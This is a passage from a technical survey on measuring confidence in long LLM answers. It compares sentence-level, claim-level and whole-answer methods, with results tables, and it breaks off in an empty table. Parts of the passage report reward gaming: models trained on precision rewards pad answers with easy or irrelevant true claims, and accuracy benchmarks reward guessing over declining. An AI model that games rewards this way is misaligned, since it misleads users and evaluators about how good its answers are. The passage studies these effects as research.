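The questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 topics from real conversations with chatbots, with search results as evidence. During training, the model answers a question several times. A frozen copy of the original model compares each sentence with the evidence and rates its truth, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers divided by ten, the penalty for stating confidence c in a sentence of truth f is

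−[f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)]

The reward for an answer falls as its average penalty rises, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. (Smaller terms reward true sentences and punish scores in the wrong format.) For a completely false sentence, the penalty grows quickly with confidence:

| Stated confidence | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 13.8 |

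The software treats a score of 10 as one millionth less than certainty, because the logarithm would otherwise be infinite. For any f, the penalty is lowest when c equals f, so sounding more or less confident than the evidence justifies never lowers the model's penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also tried preference training, in which the model sees the same sentences with two sets of scores, one from a fact-checker and one random, and learns to prefer the fact-checker's. The results are for Llama-3-8B on fixed texts and use a version of ECE for graded labels. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidence scores matches the order of the truth ratings.

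| Method | ECE, WildHallucinations | ECE, biographies | ECE, PopQA | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 | 0.638 |
| Imitating correct scores | 0.152 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.560 |
| Reward training | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.647 |
| Preference training | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.656 |

The calibration carried over to biographies and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies, although the models had not been trained on either. LoVeC's ranking was hardly better than LUQ's. LUQ's designers did not aim for calibration, so fitting a correction curve to its scores would probably close much of the gap in ECE. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed, finishing the WildHallucinations test about 20 times faster than LUQ. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, which suggests that they detect partly different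 errors.

Two sample answers show that sentence scores can identify some false sentences but miss others. In a paragraph on stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, the trained model gave a 4 to a false sentence about the disorder's cause and a 2 to a false sentence about treating it with antibiotics. It gave the other sentences 7 to 9. In a paragraph on *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case about expert testimony, the model gave an 8 to a false sentence saying that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates such evidence, and a 10 to a later sentence that correctly assigns the role to the trial judge.

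The models in these experiments date from 2024. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state a confidence score for each atomic claim, a smaller unit than the sentence.

### Why some checks need more than one claim

Some methods score a unit by turning it into a question, sampling several answers from the model, and using agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. This works only if the question has one right answer, because otherwise the model can give different answers that are all true.

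Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to show that it can be hard to write a question that has only one right answer and doesn't reveal it. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since their example also lists her as a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question reveals it. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it answers "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", for which only the complete list is correct.

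They suggest this partly explains why question-based scoring usually worked better on sentences than on claims in their tests, although they also asked two questions per sentence and only one per claim. Earlier work on semantic entropy used units of several claims each and got better results than their claim-level version.

The argument has limits. The method needs a complete answer to some question, which may be a claim, a sentence or something in between. The single claim "Elena Varga was born in 1931" answers "When was Elena Varga born?", which has one right answer, but no natural question has "She later taught in Zurich, wrote a textbook on dyes and died in 1998" as its only answer. The argument also doesn't apply to SelfCheckGPT or LUQ, which compare statements without asking questions.

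### One false detail in a sentence

The main objection to sentence scores, which Manakul and colleagues acknowledge, is that one sentence can mix true and false claims, as Varga's second sentence does. *CLATTER* (2025) counts any such sentence as unsupported. *MiniCheck* gives a real case, a one-sentence summary of an interview about airline delays. According to the summary, airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. One of the sentence's four claims is wrong, because the expert in the interview agreed with the airlines about weather.

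A single label hides the difference between one slip and a complete invention. The last sentence in this table is an extra one, with both of its claims false:

| Sentence | True claims | Yes-or-no label | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Varga was a Hungarian chemist. | 2 of 2 | correct | 1 |
| She was born in Szeged in 1931 and studied in Vienna. | 2 of 3 | incorrect | 0.67 |
| She later taught in Zurich, wrote a textbook on dyes and died in 1998. | 3 of 3 | correct | 1 |
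| She won an Olympic medal and became mayor of Graz. | 0 of 2 | incorrect | 0 |

The same problem affects confidence. Suppose again that a method gives 0.5 to each of Varga's two dates and 0.9 to every other claim. If errors are independent, the second and third sentences each have a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41 chance of being entirely true. A reader who sees only these two scores has to check six claims, although only the two dates are in serious doubt.

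Sentence boundaries are also partly a matter of style. If the model had joined the first two sentences of the original biography with "and", one sentence in two would contain an error instead of one in three, even though the facts would be the same. A program that splits text consistently can still produce units of very different sizes.

Defenders of sentence-level measurement can reply that labels don't have to be yes or no. The SelfCheckGPT data uses a three-grade scale, which shows that 45% of its 1,392 inaccurate sentences had only minor inaccuracies. But annotators agreed less with three grades than with two, scoring 0.60 rather than 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

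Grades also make a confidence score ambiguous. In LoVeC, a 6 could mean a 60% chance that a sentence is wholly true, or near-certainty that it is partly true. The grades also depend on more than the number of true claims. In the instructions for LoVeC's fact-checker, a sentence with the correct date for the Great Fire of London but a false claim that it destroyed modern skyscrapers gets 2 out of 10. A grade still doesn't show which detail is wrong.

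Flagging the doubtful words within a sentence involves a form of decomposition. Enoki, a system from Rykov and colleagues, breaks a sentence into facts that each add a little information and checks each one against a reference text. If the text supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", Enoki flags only the added detail. One version uses 35 grammar rules instead of a large language model. On one test of locating errors, it scored 49 out of 100, compared with 52 for the version with a language model.

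Locating an error within a sentence is harder than noticing that the sentence contains one. Rykov and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human labels on 100 long answers, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The automatic labels scored 0.87 for whole sentences but 0.57 for the exact words. The human annotators agreed only moderately about which characters to mark.

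## The case for measuring confidence claim by claim

Defenders of the atomic claim argue that it is the smallest piece of text that can be true or false. The token "1931" is neither on its own, and a sentence can be partly true and partly false. The claim "Elena Varga was born in 1931", which is false, has to be either true or false as a whole, so a confidence of 0.5 in it can only mean an even chance that she was born that year.

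A claim is also a convenient size to correct. An editor who learns that the birth year is wrong can change one number and leave the other seven claims alone. Unlike sentences, claims shouldn't change with the punctuation, although a different decomposer may produce a different list. One can average or multiply claim scores to get a score for the answer, but one cannot recover the eight claim scores from a single score for the whole answer.

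### Split, retrieve, verify, average

Much of the work on claims builds on a method from *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so they scored each fact separately.

FActScore has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short statements with one piece of information each.
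2. A search program finds passages about each statement in a trusted source, which was Wikipedia in the original study.
3. Another model reads the passages and the statement and decides whether the statement is true or false.
4. The score for an answer is its share of supported facts. The score for a model is the average over all the prompts that it did not decline to answer.

Averaging accuracy answer by answer gives short answers as much weight as long ones. If one answer contains a single correct claim and another contains 10 claims, 5 of them correct, the average accuracy is 75%, although only 6 of the 11 claims (55%) are correct.

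Min and colleagues first had human annotators check biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model that wrote the biographies. The scores, now dated, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

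For each of these models, the best automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human score. However, a total can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model based on Llama did, but often gave a less accurate total, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which raised the total. The smaller model's mistakes largely cancelled out in the total, but they would not in a test of calibration, which relies on the individual verdicts.

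FActScore also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly fit these assumptions. But when they examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that had been labeled unsupported, only 20 conflicted with Wikipedia or lacked any basis in it. Five were subjective, three were annotation errors, one was irrelevant to the person, and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia. So even in a favorable setting, some claims cannot be true or false.

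### A target number of facts

FActScore ignores what an answer leaves out, so the reply "Elena Varga was a chemist" would score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. They also found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT only 37.

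SAFE, an evaluation method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this with a target number of facts, K. It checks claims by searching the web, and it came with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that call for answers of several paragraphs. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopts SAFE's measure, F1@K. If an answer makes C claims and S of them are supported, then

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

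F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share-correct score, and R is recall, or how close the answer comes to the target. The result is 0 if no claim is supported. Suppose that Varga's biography competes with a one-fact reply and a much longer text:

| Answer | Correct claims | P | F1@K, K = 20 | F1@K, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Varga's biography | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
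| Longer text | 18 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The one-fact reply now comes last, as intended. But the longer text ranks first with a target of 20, despite its 12 false claims, while the original biography ranks first with a target of 8. Choosing the target, K, therefore means judging how many errors are worth accepting for more detail. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of facts in the answers of all the models being compared, so adding a model whose answers contain more facts can lower the other models' scores.

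### Support from other answers

These procedures judge whether a claim is correct, but a confidence score has to predict that verdict without using the correct answer. One of the simplest and most successful signals is how much support the claim receives from other answers to the same prompt.

Bouchard and colleagues compared several claim scores for five models, using biographies and 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The simplest score was a claim's average support across ten sampled answers. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other questions, always within 0.01 of the best method.

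For the same models and questions, the best claim scores were about 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the best sentence scores, partly because a sentence counts as correct only if all its claims are true.

It also helped to count a sampled answer against a claim when the answer neither supported nor contradicted it. A version of the score that ignores such answers did worse for every model on both sets of questions. This makes sense if well-learned facts appear in most of a model's answers but invented details appear in only one or two. Sampling more than five answers brought almost no further improvement. The scores were mediocre as probabilities, though, with an ECE rarely below 0.1.

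A cheaper approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, tested this on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, of which 28% and 25% were false, respectively. They compared it with semantic entropy and with their own method, SeSE. SeSE links each claim to the sampled answers that support it, arranges this network into nested clusters, and treats a claim as uncertain if it lies in a sparsely connected part. The table gives AUROCs for biographies and for subjects from PopQA:

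| Source of confidence | DeepSeek, biographies | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, biographies | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated within the answer | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| P(true) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Confidence that the models stated while writing was little better than guessing. Asking whether a claim was true worked much better than asking for a rating, but neither worked as well as the two entropy methods.

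### Questioning the model about a claim

Agreement among answers can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe how a model can get a person's profession wrong early in a biography and then invent a career to match. Its other biographies of that person contain much the same story, so the false claims appear well supported. Yet when the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, without the biography, the model gave inconsistent answers.

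Asking a separate question also turns a claim into a short answer, and many uncertainty methods already exist for short answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, studied 19 of these methods and tried three ways of applying them to claims. For "Elena Varga was born in 1931", the options are:

- Treat the claim as the answer to the original request for a biography.
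- Write a question, such as "When was Elena Varga born?", and treat the claim as the answer to it.
- Ask the model that question and score its new answer. If the new answer does not match the claim, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

In tests of Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 biography prompts and 50 LongFact questions, scoring a new answer generally worked best, and using the original request worked worst. This order is plausible. A model would hardly ever answer a request for a biography with only a birth year, so the claim's probability as a reply to that request means little, but a new answer is text that the model produced in reply to the question.

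Averaging the results of five questions per claim helped in almost every case. But the methods still performed noticeably worse on these claims than on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and worse on LongFact than on biographies.

A question-based score needs to compare the new answers with the original claim. In the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested, confidence depended only on whether the new answers agreed with each other. If a model wrote "1931" in the biography but replied "1921" whenever someone asked, the answers would agree perfectly and the false claim would get a high score. This, along with the difficulty of writing questions with one right answer, may help explain why the best of these scores reached AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65 on claims.

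Fan and colleagues' method, IUQ, makes this comparison and combines it with support from other answers. The model writes five answers and splits them into claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers them several times in a separate session. It estimates how far these new answers contradict the claim or the claims before it in the same original answer.

A contradiction also counts against later claims, since they may build on the same invention. If u(j) is the degree of contradiction for claim j, the total for claim i is

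W(i) = Σ u(j) × e^(−λ(i − j))

The sum runs over claim i and all earlier claims, and λ controls how quickly the effect of a contradiction fades. If the effect halves with each claim, a contradiction of 0.6 at the first claim adds 0.3 to the second and 0.15 to the third. The final score combines W with the share of sampled answers that support the claim.

Across six models, IUQ reached an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for support alone and 0.841 for the best earlier method. On LongFact it reached 0.740, compared with 0.723 for support alone. CCP, the token-based measure that corrects for wording, averaged 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact across the five models with available token probabilities.

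Most of IUQ's improvement came from the questions. On four of the models, adding them to the support score raised the average AUROC on biographies from about 0.83 to 0.85, while carrying contradictions forward added less than 0.01. The method required a lot of computation. For 235 biographies by GPT-4o, it produced 4,759 claims, more than 10,000 questions and 31,299 short answers, or about 133 answers per biography. Even so, for GPT-4o it did no better on biographies than the best earlier method.

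### What happens when correct claims earn a reward

Verdicts on claims can also provide a reward for training a model. If the reward is the share of correct claims, the model can raise it by making fewer claims or easier ones. If Varga's biography added eight safe statements, such as "Elena Varga was a person", its share of correct claims would rise from 7 in 8 to 15 in 16, with the birth year still wrong. The confidence scores would look better too, because the AUROC from the first worked example would rise from 0.93 to 0.97 if all eight additions scored above 0.5.

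*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models learn to say less when FActScore is the main reward. The paper tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had already learned to reason before answering. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, training raised precision (the share of claims that were correct) from 0.53 to 0.65, while recall against a target of 32 facts fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On LongFact, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the earlier ones only 30% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.62 and the win rate to 70%, but reduced precision to 0.57.

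Li and colleagues' alternative rewards a model for covering a checklist of facts. To build the checklist, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model and keep the important claims that Wikipedia supports. During training, the model earns a reward for including these facts without contradicting them. The reward also includes a separate model's ratings of how likely each claim is to be true. Training with only the truth ratings raised precision on LongWiki from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered recall from 0.66 to 0.37. Training with both parts raised precision to 0.55 and recall to 0.68. The checklist contains only facts that the original model already produced, so it can't reward a model for learning anything new.

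Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a different side effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the reward

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

where T is the number of claims and F is the number of supported ones. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, Varga's biography would earn 0.78 for precision, 0.02 for detail and another 0.1 if the judge preferred it.

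These are averages over six tests. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
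| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward alone, the model made more supported claims than before. One reason may be the 1 that Chen and colleagues added to the reward's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also lowers the reward for very short answers: one correct claim earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98. In an earlier stage without this reward, they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

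The win rates are low because the models make easier and less relevant claims. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model in an early experiment said that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward made this problem worse but improved both precision and the number of correct facts, so those measures would not have revealed it. Chen and colleagues' main model uses the precision and relevance rewards and sets the weight on detail to zero.

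Their results rely entirely on automatic judges, and no people checked the answers. A version of VeriScore supplied the reward, and the original VeriScore measured the outcome. The two used different underlying models.

### Training a model to rate its own claims

A reward for correctness alone penalizes a false claim equally whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang present CURE, a method that also trains the model's confidence. The model first reasons about the question and notes uncertain points. It then lists the claims it will make, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might give 0.95 to "Elena Varga was a chemist" and 0.3 to "Elena Varga was born in 1931". The model writes the final answer from this list, so CURE doesn't need a separate decomposer.

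Training has three stages. In the first, the model imitates examples in this format. VeriScore checks the claims in these examples, and a larger model corrects the confidence scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards the model for making relevant, checkable claims that match its reasoning.

The second stage trains the model's calibration with pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different confidence scores. The model learns to prefer the corrected scores, much as in LoVeC's preference training for sentences.

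The third stage rewards correct claims. An output with N claims earns

Σ (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. With ε = 0.6, a correct claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. Varga's biography would earn 7 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 2.2, while the one-fact reply would earn 0.4. Adding a claim therefore pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. This removes the incentive to say little, although easy claims still pay as much as difficult ones, so CURE also requires the claims to be relevant. The training signal in this stage skips the confidence scores, to avoid undoing the calibration.

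Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with Chen and colleagues' model, which started from the same base. FactBench contains difficult questions from real chatbot conversations. The original model's confidence comes from its token probabilities.

| Test | Correct claims, Chen and colleagues | Correct claims, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
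| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The gain on biographies is 18.8 percentage points, or 39.9% in relative terms. But the two sets of accuracy figures are based on different ways of counting claims. VeriScore extracted the claims from the finished answers of Chen and colleagues' model, while CURE produced its own list. Some of the difference could come from how the text was divided into claims.

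CURE improved the ranking of claims on the first two tests but not on biographies, where its ECE was also worse than the original model's (0.19 compared with 0.12). Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's low accuracy, which matched its uniformly low confidence. That could explain the difference in ECE, but not the lack of improvement in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

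The separate stages appear to matter. When Liu and Wang instead combined correctness and the Brier score in one reward, accuracy on FactBench was almost as high, at up to 83.9%, but the AUROC reached only 0.62. About 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were correct, so high confidence was nearly always rewarded. The reward also applied to whole outputs with different claims, which made it hard for the model to learn whether the reward was due to its claims or its confidence scores.

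Once trained, the model can leave out claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and show the reader the scores for the rest. Raising the threshold makes the answer more accurate but less complete, and requires no retraining. The penalty per claim, ε, has to be set before training and determines how well the model can balance accuracy and completeness. With ε = 1, a correct claim gains nothing and a false one loses a point, so adding a claim can never improve the model's result in training, and its recall fell accordingly. Of the values Liu and Wang tried, 0.6 gave the best balance.

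## The case for one confidence score for the whole answer

People usually act on an answer as a whole. A nurse follows a set of dosing instructions, a programmer runs a program and an editor prints a biography. Defenders of a single score therefore argue that confidence should estimate whether the whole text is good enough to use. Suppose a model makes eight statements about a medicine. Seven are correct, and the eighth gives ten times the right dose. The share-correct score is 87.5%, the same as for Varga's biography with its wrong birth year, but the dose error could kill someone.

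Giving important claims more weight would solve that problem, but some faults aren't errors in any one claim. A summary of a patient's record can list every drug correctly and leave out an allergy to penicillin. An argument can have true premises and a true conclusion that doesn't follow from them. A biography can spend most of its length on an accusation that a court dismissed, and mislead the reader even though every sentence is true. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (2025), a review of how people grade medical summaries, lists omission separately from hallucination. Evaluators can count a fact as omitted if a medical professional would have included it.

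Computer programs are the clearest case for a single confidence score, because one wrong line can stop a program from working even if every other line is right.

A single score reflects such faults only if the grader whose verdict it predicts takes them into account. A grader who looks only for false statements will mark the summary that omits the allergy as correct, whichever unit is used.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

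P(True), which earlier sections applied to single claims, began as a way to judge complete answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its own "proposed answer" and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They took the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence in the answer.

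Without examples in the prompt, the scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples with known verdicts made them reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC less.

Showing the model some of its own sampled answers also improved its judgment on all the short-answer tasks. For the question of who was the third US president, the prompt listed five samples, two of them "Thomas Jefferson", and then asked whether "James Monroe" was right. The samples helped less with programs and written solutions to maths problems, perhaps because five programs are harder to compare than five names.

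Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, before it wrote an answer, how likely it was to be correct. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of about 0.67. The resulting score, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On school maths problems the AUROC was only 0.62, but it rose to 0.75 when the training also covered arithmetic, programming and a word-prediction task. This kind of score needs no decomposer, but it is the same for good and bad answers to the same question.

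These models are now old, but the method has also worked on longer text, where Seifi and colleagues found that it predicted errors better than token entropy did.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

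1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Vienna" and "She studied in Vienna" both answer "Where did Elena Varga study?" in the same way, so they belong together.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, computed by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group and rescaling the group totals to sum to 1. When token probabilities aren't available, a simpler version estimates P(c) as the fraction of samples in group c.

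Suppose that six of ten answers name Vienna, three name Budapest and one names Graz. With the simpler version, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If all ten answers use different words, an entropy over exact wordings would be the same in each of these cases:

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All name Vienna | 2.30 | 0 |
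| Six Vienna, three Budapest, one Graz | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The answers were about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. P(True) improved as the models grew, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

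The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Like other sampling methods, it misses errors the model repeats from sample to sample. It can also group answers wrongly. When the model was asked what year a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

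Semantic entropy is also a property of the question. In the example above, the score is 0.90 whether the reader sees "Vienna" or "Budapest", although the model is twice as likely to answer "Vienna".

### Why semantic entropy needs smaller units in long texts

Ten biographies of Varga would probably contain ten different selections of facts. No biography would imply another, so each would form its own group. The entropy would be 2.30 whether the model knew her life well or invented all of it.

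Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve this, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this variation reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves, so they split the text into claims. For each claim, a language model generated six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy across the six questions, with the claim itself counted among the answers.

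They tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method ranked the claims better than a version of P(True) did. However, when each method discarded the fifth of the claims it scored as most doubtful, the claims left by P(True) were slightly more accurate. Most of the method's errors came from badly targeted questions.

This is a real concession by the developers of one of the best-known answer-level methods. Asking whether two texts mean the same thing works only if each text has one main point. But the concession is about how to measure confidence, and a reader may still need a single judgment of the whole biography. P(True) can provide one without comparing meanings, and averaging the claim scores can also produce a score for the whole answer.

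### Short questions and the option to decline

Many tests of factual knowledge avoid the problem of choosing a unit by asking for a single fact. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. If the question is "When was Elena Varga born?", the reply "1921" is both the claim and the whole answer, so it makes no difference which of the two gets the confidence score. The reply can still be marked wrongly if the question's label is incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions because the original had incorrect labels, repeated questions and too many questions on some topics.

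Short questions introduce a different choice. A model that is unsure of Varga's birth year can leave it out of a biography and still write something useful. If a user asks only for the year, the model has to guess or decline. SimpleQA therefore has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. (The answer error rates in developers' system cards and in AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, also depend on how often a model declines.)

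OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last row follows from the other three:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads once L exceeds about 0.04.

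### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose and improve their models, so they end up with models that guess.

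If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. CURE applies the same principle to individual claims by deducting a fixed amount for each one.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make such errors. They count a text as an error if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. Any language model can classify texts as valid or invalid by accepting those it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that if a model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. No classifier can learn facts that follow no pattern and are missing from the training text, such as most people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the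 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

This proof uses the whole answer as its unit but gives no reason to prefer it. A biography with one falsehood counts the same as one with eight. In a version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination is hard to define for answers with several vague claims. They avoid the difficulty by analyzing an abstract set of errors.

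The *Nature* article also tests how accuracy scores affect a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1:

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
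|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. When they did this, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the check, all four models were overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9, where their scores were negative and they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state a penalty.

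Declining to answer also withholds too much when the answer is long. In the earlier example, Varga's whole biography had a 0.13 chance of being correct. A system that withheld it for that reason would keep seven true claims from the reader along with the false one. Leaving out only the birth year would be better, but that requires a score for a unit smaller than the whole answer.

### Confidence in each degree of correctness

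A long answer can also be partly right, so a single score for it is ambiguous in the same way as LoVeC's sentence grades. The score could be the chance that the answer is entirely correct or its degree of correctness. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the single number with a distribution that gives a separate confidence for each degree of correctness.

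One way to obtain it is to have the model grade its answer several times from 0 to 5 and record how often it gives each grade. Suppose that it grades two biographies ten times each:

| Grades | Average, out of 1 | Confidence that the answer deserves a 5 | Confidence that it deserves at least a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 every time | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 five times, 3 five times | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are the same, but the first is better for someone who needs a good answer and can accept minor flaws, while only the second offers a chance of a perfect answer.

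Another way is to sample more answers and measure how similar each one is to the original. This assumes that similarity reflects correctness, but an answer that is 80% similar to another needn't be 80% correct.

The true quality of the answer is also a distribution, because competent graders can disagree. Huang and colleagues measure calibration by comparing the model's confidence in each grade with how often answers receive that grade. They then average the differences, giving more weight to common grades.

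The results below are averages over five models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, and the other task is summarizing news articles. The correlation is between the expected and actual grades.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, ASQA | Correlation, ASQA | Calibration error, news | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
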